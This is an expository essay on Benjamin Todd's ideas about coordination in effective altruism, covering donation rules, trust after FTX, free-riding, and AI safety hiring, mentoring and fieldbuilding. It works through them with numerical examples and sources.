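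Under the threshold rule, a donor who finds a charity clearly above the community bar gives until she has filled its funding gap or covered half of it. She only needs to compare the charity with the bar, which reduces the research she has to do and lets donors specialise in fields they know. Setting the bar is difficult. If it is too low, the money runs out before better projects appear, and if it is too high, money goes unspent while good projects wait for funding.

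Todd extends the approach to investments, treating the community's money as a single fund in which one holding can fail without damaging the rest. If one large donor holds mostly Facebook stock, the others should avoid it. A donor may reasonably keep all her wealth in one private business if the other donors do not own it.

### Community capital and infrastructure

Community capital is a community's ability to do good in the future. Todd suggests that it is roughly

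community capital = (sum of members' career capital) × (coordination ability)

Coordination ability depends on the group's norms, reputation and shared systems. Todd thinks the multiplication could explain why small, well-coordinated groups, such as the campaign to ban landmines, can compete with much larger ones. It also implies that a community can grow without increasing its capital. If its membership doubles with people as able as the existing members, but its coordination ability halves, its capital stays the same (2 × ½ = 1). If coordination ability falls by only a quarter, capital grows by half (2 × ¾ = 1.5). Todd expects growth to reduce coordination ability somewhat, because news and norms spread less easily in a larger group.

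People who never speak to each other can still do a lot of good, but the formula, taken literally, implies that a group with no coordination ability has no capital. It makes more sense to treat coordination ability as a multiplier that equals 1 when everybody works alone. Nobody has measured coordination ability, so a community cannot use the formula to decide whether to recruit another hundred members or help the existing ones work together.

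Todd's main suggestion for improving coordination is infrastructure, meaning shared systems that help members find information, partners and resources. A community of 100 people can spread job news by word of mouth, but one with thousands of members and dozens of organisations cannot, so 80,000 Hours set up a job board in 2017. EA Global conferences and local groups bring people together, the EA Forum lets them publish what they know, and EA Funds pools small donations so that donors can share the cost of research. By 2020, Todd thought the community most lacked infrastructure, management and specialist skills, and a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours suggested that coordination might be the next shortage.

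In his 2017 talk, Todd argued that infrastructure becomes more valuable as a group grows. Making 1,000 people 1 per cent more effective is like adding 10 people, and doing the same for 10,000 people is like adding 100. A job board that takes five people to run and makes everyone 1 per cent more effective would be worth having once the community has more than 500 members. This assumes that the benefit to each person stays the same as the group grows. Todd accepts that the best projects get taken first, so the value of the remaining ones could rise or fall.

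### Why the norms matter

Allison and Bettina's agreement to swap causes was a prisoner's dilemma, and so are many ordinary favors. In a single exchange, whatever other people do, you come out ahead by accepting help and giving none. Todd explains how people escape this by drawing on tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Researchers submitted programs that played the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. The winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

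Suppose two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Over ten rounds, tit for tat loses to a constant defector by 9 points to 14. But two players using tit for tat earn 30 each, while two constant defectors earn 10 each. A player who meets one opponent of each kind therefore scores 39 with tit for tat and 24 by always defecting. Axelrod concluded that a successful player is never the first to defect, answers defection with defection, does not envy the other's score, and is easy to understand. Todd thinks real communities have even more reason to cooperate, because people also hear when someone else has been cheated.

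He distinguishes four types of trade:

- **Barter** is an explicit swap, such as help with maths homework for help with Chinese. You have to find someone who has what you want and wants what you have.
- **Trade for money** removes the need for such a match, but buyers still have to check what they are getting, which is difficult with research or management.
- **Indirect and pre-emptive trade** means doing favors in the hope that you or others will benefit later. Senior professionals may mentor juniors, for instance, who are expected to mentor the next generation.
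- **"Trade+"** is help given for nothing, because the other person's success is also yours. It is possible only in a shared-aims community, whose members each count the others' success as partly their own.

With each successive type, people bargain and check less but rely more on trust. Todd knew of someone who lent another member $10,000 to learn software engineering. The borrower repaid the loan and donated much more than they otherwise would have. A lender who had misjudged the borrower's aims could have lost the money and achieved nothing.

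This is why Todd wants members to be more honest, helpful and friendly than is normal, and more willing to compromise. He illustrates compromise with a choice between two options:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| **Value by your standards** | 10 | 11 |
| **Value by others' standards** | 30 | 10 |

A single player chooses B. Todd usually recommends A, because the others' enthusiasm is evidence that you have underrated it, and because giving up 1 unit so that they gain 20 earns goodwill. Even with nothing in return, A is worth choosing if you value one of their units at more than a twentieth of yours. But if they rated A at 30 when they really valued it at 12, they would gain only 2 units, and you should choose A for their sake only if you value one of their units at more than half of yours. Rewarding strong feelings with concessions therefore gives community members a reason to exaggerate,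 so compromise also depends on honesty.

Todd's rule for risky actions is to follow the group's median view. The rule responds to a problem he takes from the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Tom Douglas, who imagined scientists deciding whether to publish a discovery that could help someone make a biological weapon. If each of ten scientists independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking publication is safe, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will publish.

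### FTX and the limits of trust

In a passage he dates to 2017, Todd wrote that a major scandal was perhaps the most likely cause of a serious setback for effective altruism. He reasoned that as a community grows, most of what its members do matters less to its reputation, but one shocking story can spread however large the group is. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist donor who later went to prison for fraud. The Week's *What crypto's collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* reported that the collapse had discredited the movement.

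80,000 Hours acknowledged in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) that it had held up Sam Bankman-Fried as a positive example and had written about encouraging him to earn to give. William MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX*, "I had put my trust in Sam." Todd later said in *I think I made a mistake to publicly affiliate 80,000 Hours* that he regretted linking the charity with Bankman-Fried so publicly.

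In 2023 Todd also decided to stop acting as if effective altruists were more trustworthy than average. He still thought the typical member probably was, but he now assumed that more than one in a hundred might be reckless or deceptive, and that others could not easily tell who they were. He still favored cooperating by default, with checks on anyone in an influential position. He also became less confident that a community's culture could restrain reckless or deceptive members, so he put more weight on governance.

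High trust made the community more exposed to the fraud at FTX, because members who trusted Bankman-Fried lent him their credibility. But trust did not cause the fraud, and it does not fully explain why people missed it, since professional investors and journalists were deceived too. Tit for tat offers little protection against such fraud because it punishes only defections that someone has noticed. By the time outsiders learned what had happened at FTX, customers had already lost access to billions of dollars.

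At Todd's figure of one in a hundred, a member who does a thousand small favors would waste ten on people who exploit them. That is tolerable if it saves her from having to check the other 990. The same rate is alarming when one person controls a large share of the community's money. Trade+ is therefore well suited to advice and introductions, but it is not a reliable way to protect large sums.

FTX was also the kind of concentrated holding that Todd's investment advice can justify, but its failure damaged the reputations of people who had never owned any of it. Todd estimated that the loss of funds had roughly doubled the bar for new grants, so projects that had barely qualified before no longer did.

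In May 2023, 80,000 Hours (2023) listed *Doing good together* among the articles it had changed most in response to the collapse of FTX. The organisation now put slightly less emphasis on joining the effective altruism community and more on character and on avoiding acts that seem very wrong by ordinary standards. It thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's "naive maximising" had contributed to the disaster. This points to a weakness in defending honesty by its effects on coordination. Unlike a firm commitment to honesty, that defence may seem not to apply to someone who expects never to be caught.

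### Free-riding between altruists

Todd thinks a shared aim makes coordination failures less likely. Sbehmer (2020), in *Effective altruism and free riding*, argues that unselfish people face prisoner's dilemmas whenever their values differ. Suppose a utilitarian and an environmentalist have $1,000 each. The utilitarian thinks AI safety is 50 per cent more valuable than work on climate change, and the environmentalist thinks the same of nature conservation. Neither values the other's favorite. If each funds their own favorite, each gets the equivalent of $1,500 spent on climate change. If both fund climate work, each gets $2,000. But either could do better by funding their own favorite while the other funds climate work, which would get them $1,500 plus $1,000, or $2,500.

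On this view, the usual advice to work on neglected problems is advice to free-ride. Effective altruists leave climate change to governments and other donors, and spend their money on causes that few others value. In the discussion of *Effective altruism and free riding*, a commenter objected that the example depends on the causes being of similar value. With two donors, cooperation helps only if each thinks their favorite cause is less than twice as valuable as climate work. If the utilitarian thinks AI safety is ten times as valuable, she gets 10,000 units by acting alone and 2,000 by cooperating. Another commenter pointed out that the climate movement is not an agent that can notice a favor and return it. Sbehmer answered that the danger was that if others adopted the same method, each group would abandon what everyone values for what only it values.

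Someone replying for 80,000 Hours conceded that the charity had treated coordination as an "advanced" consideration and might need to start from cooperation instead. They suggested asking how the whole world should ideally divide its efforts, then working on whatever falls furthest short of that ideal. They expected this to lead to much the same priorities, since most people would like more protection against threats to human survival. Sbehmer thought this "would be a very convenient coincidence" for a group with such unusual values. Sbehmer was less worried about free-riding within effective altruism, where people already emphasise cooperation. But members would still underfund the EA Forum, EA Funds and good norms, Sbehmer wrote, if each supported only their own cause.

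### Central planning and one large funder

The portfolio approach requires someone to judge which spread of people is best. Todd sees a dilemma in this, because a few decision-makers can coordinate more easily, but combining many people's judgements usually gives more accurate results. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving provides most of the money given in the name of effective altruism, and was 80,000 Hours' own largest funder as of 2023. The charity would prefer more diverse funding and would welcome rival providers of career advice.

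Michael Plant (2023), in *What is effective altruism?*, rejects the idea of a common plan for effective altruism. He compares it to a farmers' market, where people with different aims need only agree that the market should be fair. He complains that the market's organisers also have stalls, because most trustees of the body that ran the community's main conferences and forum had worked for funders or organisations in the community. One buyer also dominates the market, with 60 per cent of the purchasing power by his rough estimate, so charities have reason to offer what that buyer wants. Plant proposes that members elect some or all of the trustees.

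Todd's rules for donors do not work well under these conditions. Suppose the large funder has $60 million and everyone else has $40 million. If no donor may supply more than half of any charity's budget, the large funder can only match the others' $40 million, and $20 million stays unspent. The community must then break the rule, leave good projects unfunded or find more donors. Todd doubted that finding more donors would be easy. He calculated that one billionaire gives as much as about 5,000 Google engineers donating 30 per cent of their income, more people than were in the whole community. Large funders sometimes give others money to distribute on their behalf, but Plant doubts that this helps. Nothing changes if the recipients fund what the large funder would have funded anyway, and if they fund different things, the large funder may decide not to give them money again.

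## How the ideas apply to AI safety careers and hiring

AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people did this full time in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. The field is now too large for everyone to know who is applying for which jobs, but small enough that having a few dozen people in the wrong jobs would matter.

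Todd's own examples treat AI as one part of a wider portfolio. Greg Lewis, the doctor who chose pandemic work, could have retrained in machine learning or earned to give, as someone in his position acting alone might have done. His choice makes sense for a community that wants both problems solved, but a community concerned only with AI would have had no pandemic job for him. The two kinds of community are easy to confuse because AI safety and effective altruism overlap, though only partly, as 80,000 Hours notes. Todd pictures each person's communities as concentric rings and suggests coordinating most closely with those whose aims you share most.

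### Spreading effort over different timelines

Todd's article recommends a talk in which Cotton-Barratt (2017), then at the Future of Humanity Institute, applied the portfolio approach to AI. He was unsure when AI would transform society, so he described four scenarios and what would help in each.

| Years until transformative AI | What would help |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Assisting people who already have influence, since it is too late to start a degree |
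| 10 to 25 | Building careers, networks and academic fields |
| 25 to 60 | Laying solid foundations for technical research and governance |
| More than 60 | Building broad institutions that later generations can use |

One could choose which scenario to prepare for by multiplying the probability of each by one's leverage in it (how much a year of work would change the outcome) and taking the highest result. Cotton-Barratt warned against doing this naively, because leverage differs between people and falls as others take the best opportunities. Suppose a community gives short, medium and long timelines probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, and its leverage in them is 2, 1 and 0.5. The products are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. If everyone chose the highest, nobody would prepare for medium or long timelines. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, the community should split its people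 in proportion to the products, or about 50, 42 and 8 per cent.

Cotton-Barratt also thought most people should not quit their jobs to do safety research, which requires unusual skills. He compared deciding who should do it to giving Harry, Hermione and Ron one task each when Hermione is the best at all three. He added that work aimed at one scenario can do harm in another. For example, if people announce that AI will definitely arrive in five years and it takes 25, the public may ignore later warnings.

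In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd similarly applied comparative advantage to AI timelines. He considered three scenarios, in which AI might automate AI research within a few years, in the early 2030s, or only after a plateau that could last decades. He advised younger people to lean towards the medium scenario, because someone who spends ten years rising through government may end up with 10 or even 100 times as much influence as a new graduate. People with established careers can concentrate on the short one.

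In another interview that month, The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd argued that a year of training that makes you 20 per cent more productive is worthwhile even if you have only five years to act. This is slightly too optimistic, because four years at 1.2 times your usual output produce 4.8 years' worth of work, compared with 5 if you skip the training. For the training to increase your total output, it would have to make you more than 25 per cent more productive, or you would need more than six years, including the training year.

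### Todd's advice in 2026

Todd gave these interviews to mark the release of his rewritten career guide, which 80,000 Hours describes as "cause-agnostic". The problems he ranks highest are the loss of human control over AI systems and the use of AI to concentrate power in a few hands. He estimated that only 1,000 or 2,000 people work full time on the loss of control, while between 100,000 and a million work on making AI more capable. He said technical researchers are still useful, but organisations also report shortages in operations, communications and policy.

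Around 2016 Todd wrote that it was a good time to work on AI, but he kept building the effective altruism community. That work suited his skills, and a community of people willing to change causes is valuable while nobody knows which cause will matter most. As he came to expect powerful AI sooner, the case for this indirect work weakened, and in recent years he has worked on AI directly. He told 80,000 Hours that he almost wished he had followed his own advice earlier.

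80,000 Hours made a similar shift in March 2025, when it announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. A community can benefit from one careers adviser specialising in AI, provided that others cover the remaining causes. But surveys suggest that 80,000 Hours has been the largest single entry point into effective altruism, so its decision also affects how the whole community is spread across causes.

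When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked how to compare careers, Todd listed five factors: impact, career capital, personal fit, job satisfaction and other personal goals, and exploration value, meaning what a job teaches you about which jobs suit you. The list did not include relative fit, the factor that coordination adds. He may have been giving a general audience the short version, since the article on coordination still includes it. His simplest advice was to list a few options that could do a lot of good and pick the one that suits you best, which you can do without knowing what anyone else is doing.

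Todd applied community thinking to the choice between joining an organisation and founding one. He said entrepreneurial people tend to undervalue joining because making an existing organisation 5 per cent more effective feels less satisfying than creating something new. Yet in an organisation of 40 people, a 5 per cent improvement is worth as much as two extra staff. He gave the example of METR, which measures what AI systems can do. It had ideas for about 20 useful projects but enough staff for only two or three.

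### Which people are scarce

The best evidence on what employers want comes from MATS Research, which runs a training fellowship for AI safety researchers. In late 2025 its researcher John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors well, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision. They rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because a bad hire would do too much harm.

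These impressions come from interviews rather than counts of vacancies, and few of the interviews covered governance. MATS also has an interest in concluding that fellowships are important routes into jobs. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally assessed it.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published sources, estimates that research fellowships will add 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to the supply of juniors in 2026, although many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. That is at least as many people as Todd estimates work full time on loss of control. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. The field could double in a year if this year's fellows from all programmes entered the field at the same rate, but that seems unlikely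 because other programmes are often shorter or less prestigious, and some people may attend more than one.

The review's author had worked around AI safety for only four months and acknowledged relying on a few organisations, especially MATS. The acceptance rates come from the author's own unpublished research and are based on applications, so one person who applies to ten programmes counts ten times.

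Generalists, who run programmes, manage people and keep organisations working, seem harder to find. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that only about 300 people will complete fellowships for non-research roles in 2026. It also reports that a policy fellowship at IAPS, a think tank, drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run the fellowship drew only a few qualified ones. Leaders across the field broadly agreed that many people in research or policy should instead do fieldbuilding, which means recruiting, training and connecting others.

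But a ratio of roughly seven research fellows to one generalist is hard to interpret without knowing how many jobs of each kind there are. The ratio would be about right if there were also seven research jobs for every generalist job. Employers may also be making the shortage worse. The review says that generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet expectations, and that there are "close to no pools" of experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety community. A commenter replied that environmental, labour and religious movements have been organising people for decades. If their organisers could learn enough about AI safety in a few months, the shortage would partly be a failure to recruit and train them, but the review's author thinks they would need much longer.

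The case for fieldbuilding also depends on replaceability. BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs courses on AI safety, has taught more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work in the field full time. 80,000 Hours calculates that if the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10 per cent more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers. This estimate leaves out the applicants they displaced. If half of the 100 took jobs that equally good applicants would have filled, the field gained 50 workers, plus whatever the displaced applicants went on to contribute. 80,000 Hours argues that the best candidate is often much better than the second best, in which case displacement matters less.

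Grantmakers are also scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and reports that they miss promising projects because they lack time. One grantmaker told the author that the field usually loses too much when a senior safety expert moves into grantmaking, so funders often hire juniors and let them learn. Like Dave in Todd's example, a junior may be worse at the job but give up less to take it. As the review points out, this grantmaker had started young, and so had a personal reason to defend the practice.

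### When a researcher should manage

Mentors and juniors are complements, which is one of Todd's conditions for comparative advantage to matter. Suppose Omar produces 9 units of good research a year and Nadia produces 4. Each of the four juniors in their organisation produces 1 unit unsupervised, 2.5 under Nadia and 3 under Omar. Managing the juniors is a full-time job.

| Who manages | Omar's research | Nadia's research | Juniors' research | Total |
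|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 9 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| **Nadia** | 9 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| **Omar** | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

Nadia should manage even though Omar would do it better, because she gives up less research. Managing adds 6 units to the juniors' work and takes 4 from her own. If there were only two juniors, it would add 3 and still take 4, so she should stay in research.

In Todd's sense, managing is Nadia's comparative advantage even if she is better at research, because no one else in the field would give up less by managing. 80,000 Hours uses the term differently when it writes that experienced staff sometimes have to manage "even if it isn't their comparative advantage".

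Nadia may still not want the job. According to the review, people who lead AI safety organisations often get little in return for the extra risk and responsibility, while researchers have more status. 80,000 Hours adds that the median technical job pays more than the median fieldbuilding job. Employers who want researchers like Nadia to manage may have to pay them at least as much as they would earn doing research.

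### Passing on candidates

Todd's second condition is that people respond to one another, which requires knowing what the community needs. Yet the review found almost nothing public about what governance organisations want, little about funders other than Coefficient Giving, and no reliable recent count of people in the field. So a student deciding between policy and operations cannot tell which is short of people. If she narrowly misses a place on a fellowship, other programmes may never hear of her.

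Such misses are partly luck, because even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Suppose a strong candidate has a 30 per cent chance at each of five programmes but applies to only one. If that programme passes her application to the other four and they judge it independently, her chance of a place rises to about 83 per cent. In practice it would rise less, since programmes look for some of the same things. If all five would fill their places anyway, she would take someone else's. But according to the review, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so referring candidates could fill places that now stay empty.

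The review suggests low-effort ways to do this. Programmes could tell near-misses how close they came, list similar programmes in rejection emails, let strong candidates skip the first round at other programmes, or share a database of applicants who consent. The people MATS interviewed wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence. One explained that general praise is little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some also wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

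A shared evaluation system could also spread mistakes. If five employers relied on the same mentor's low score, a candidate would in effect get one chance instead of five. Employers could reduce this risk by using the scores to invite people to interview but not to rule them out.

### Disagreement about AI companies

Responding to others is worth less when you disagree about what they should be doing. People in AI safety disagree sharply about whether to work at the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that these companies have some of the strongest safety research teams and can put their findings into practice, but that joining them may speed up a dangerous technology. He thinks much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. People who think one is very likely, and see little hope in safety research,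 want an indefinite pause in AI development, while those who expect development to continue and probably turn out well are more willing to join the companies.

This can change the value of freeing someone up. In the earlier example, Amy took a job worth 10 and had a 0.8 chance of freeing Bob for something worth 7, so her impact was 7.6. Suppose Bob would go to a safety job at an AI company. Someone who thinks that job does harm and values it at −5 instead of 7 would calculate Amy's impact as 10 − 8 − 4 = −2, because she has probably sent Bob to the company. People who disagree about the value of Bob's new job can therefore disagree about whether Amy should take hers, even if they agree on every fact about her job.

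Todd suggests a portfolio in which some people build support for an international pause while others prepare for a world without one. He would also like some people who worry about safety to work at every leading company, since the first few could take the easiest opportunities to reduce risk or raise an alarm. Diminishing returns support this only if the work does some good, so somebody who thinks company jobs are harmful will want nobody in them. Building support for a pause and preparing for a world without one may also work against each other, since Todd accepts that safety research sometimes makes AI more capable.

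Todd is cautious about who should join AI companies. He said people who disagree with a company's mission tend to leave within a few years, and those who stay become more like their colleagues. He also warned applicants to question their motives if they conclude that they can help most by joining a famous company that pays well. As one safeguard, he suggested writing down in advance what would make you act and sharing it with friends who will hold you to it.

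### Automation and the supply of senior people

AI is also changing which human skills are scarce. MATS's interviewees reported that engineers at some leading companies now use AI agents to build entire software features. Senior engineers benefit more because they notice the agents' bad designs, while juniors often accept poor code that somebody has to rewrite later.

MATS distinguishes "Iterators", who quickly run experiments within an existing line of research, from "Connectors", who start new ones, and "Amplifiers", who manage projects and help others work. In late 2025 employers mostly wanted Iterators. Demand for Amplifiers was growing, and most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine work. Todd explained this pattern to 80,000 Hours using complementarity, an idea he also applies to people. When AI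 speeds up part of a job, the remaining parts limit how much gets done and become more valuable, until AI can do those too. For instance, engineers who each direct ten AI agents struggle to review all the code.

If organisations need fewer juniors, they have less reason to train them, but senior researchers start as juniors. Suppose that training a junior takes an organisation 1 unit of work, and that the trained person later adds 3 units for whichever of ten organisations hires them. If all ten are equally likely to hire them, the organisation that does the training can expect only 0.3 units in return. A self-interested organisation would decline, although the field as a whole would gain 2 units. An organisation that fully shared the others' aims would count all 3 units and go ahead. Where aims are only partly shared, a funder could pay for the training, as the funders of MATS and other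 fellowships already do in part. This works only if the juniors become senior before AI can do senior work as well.
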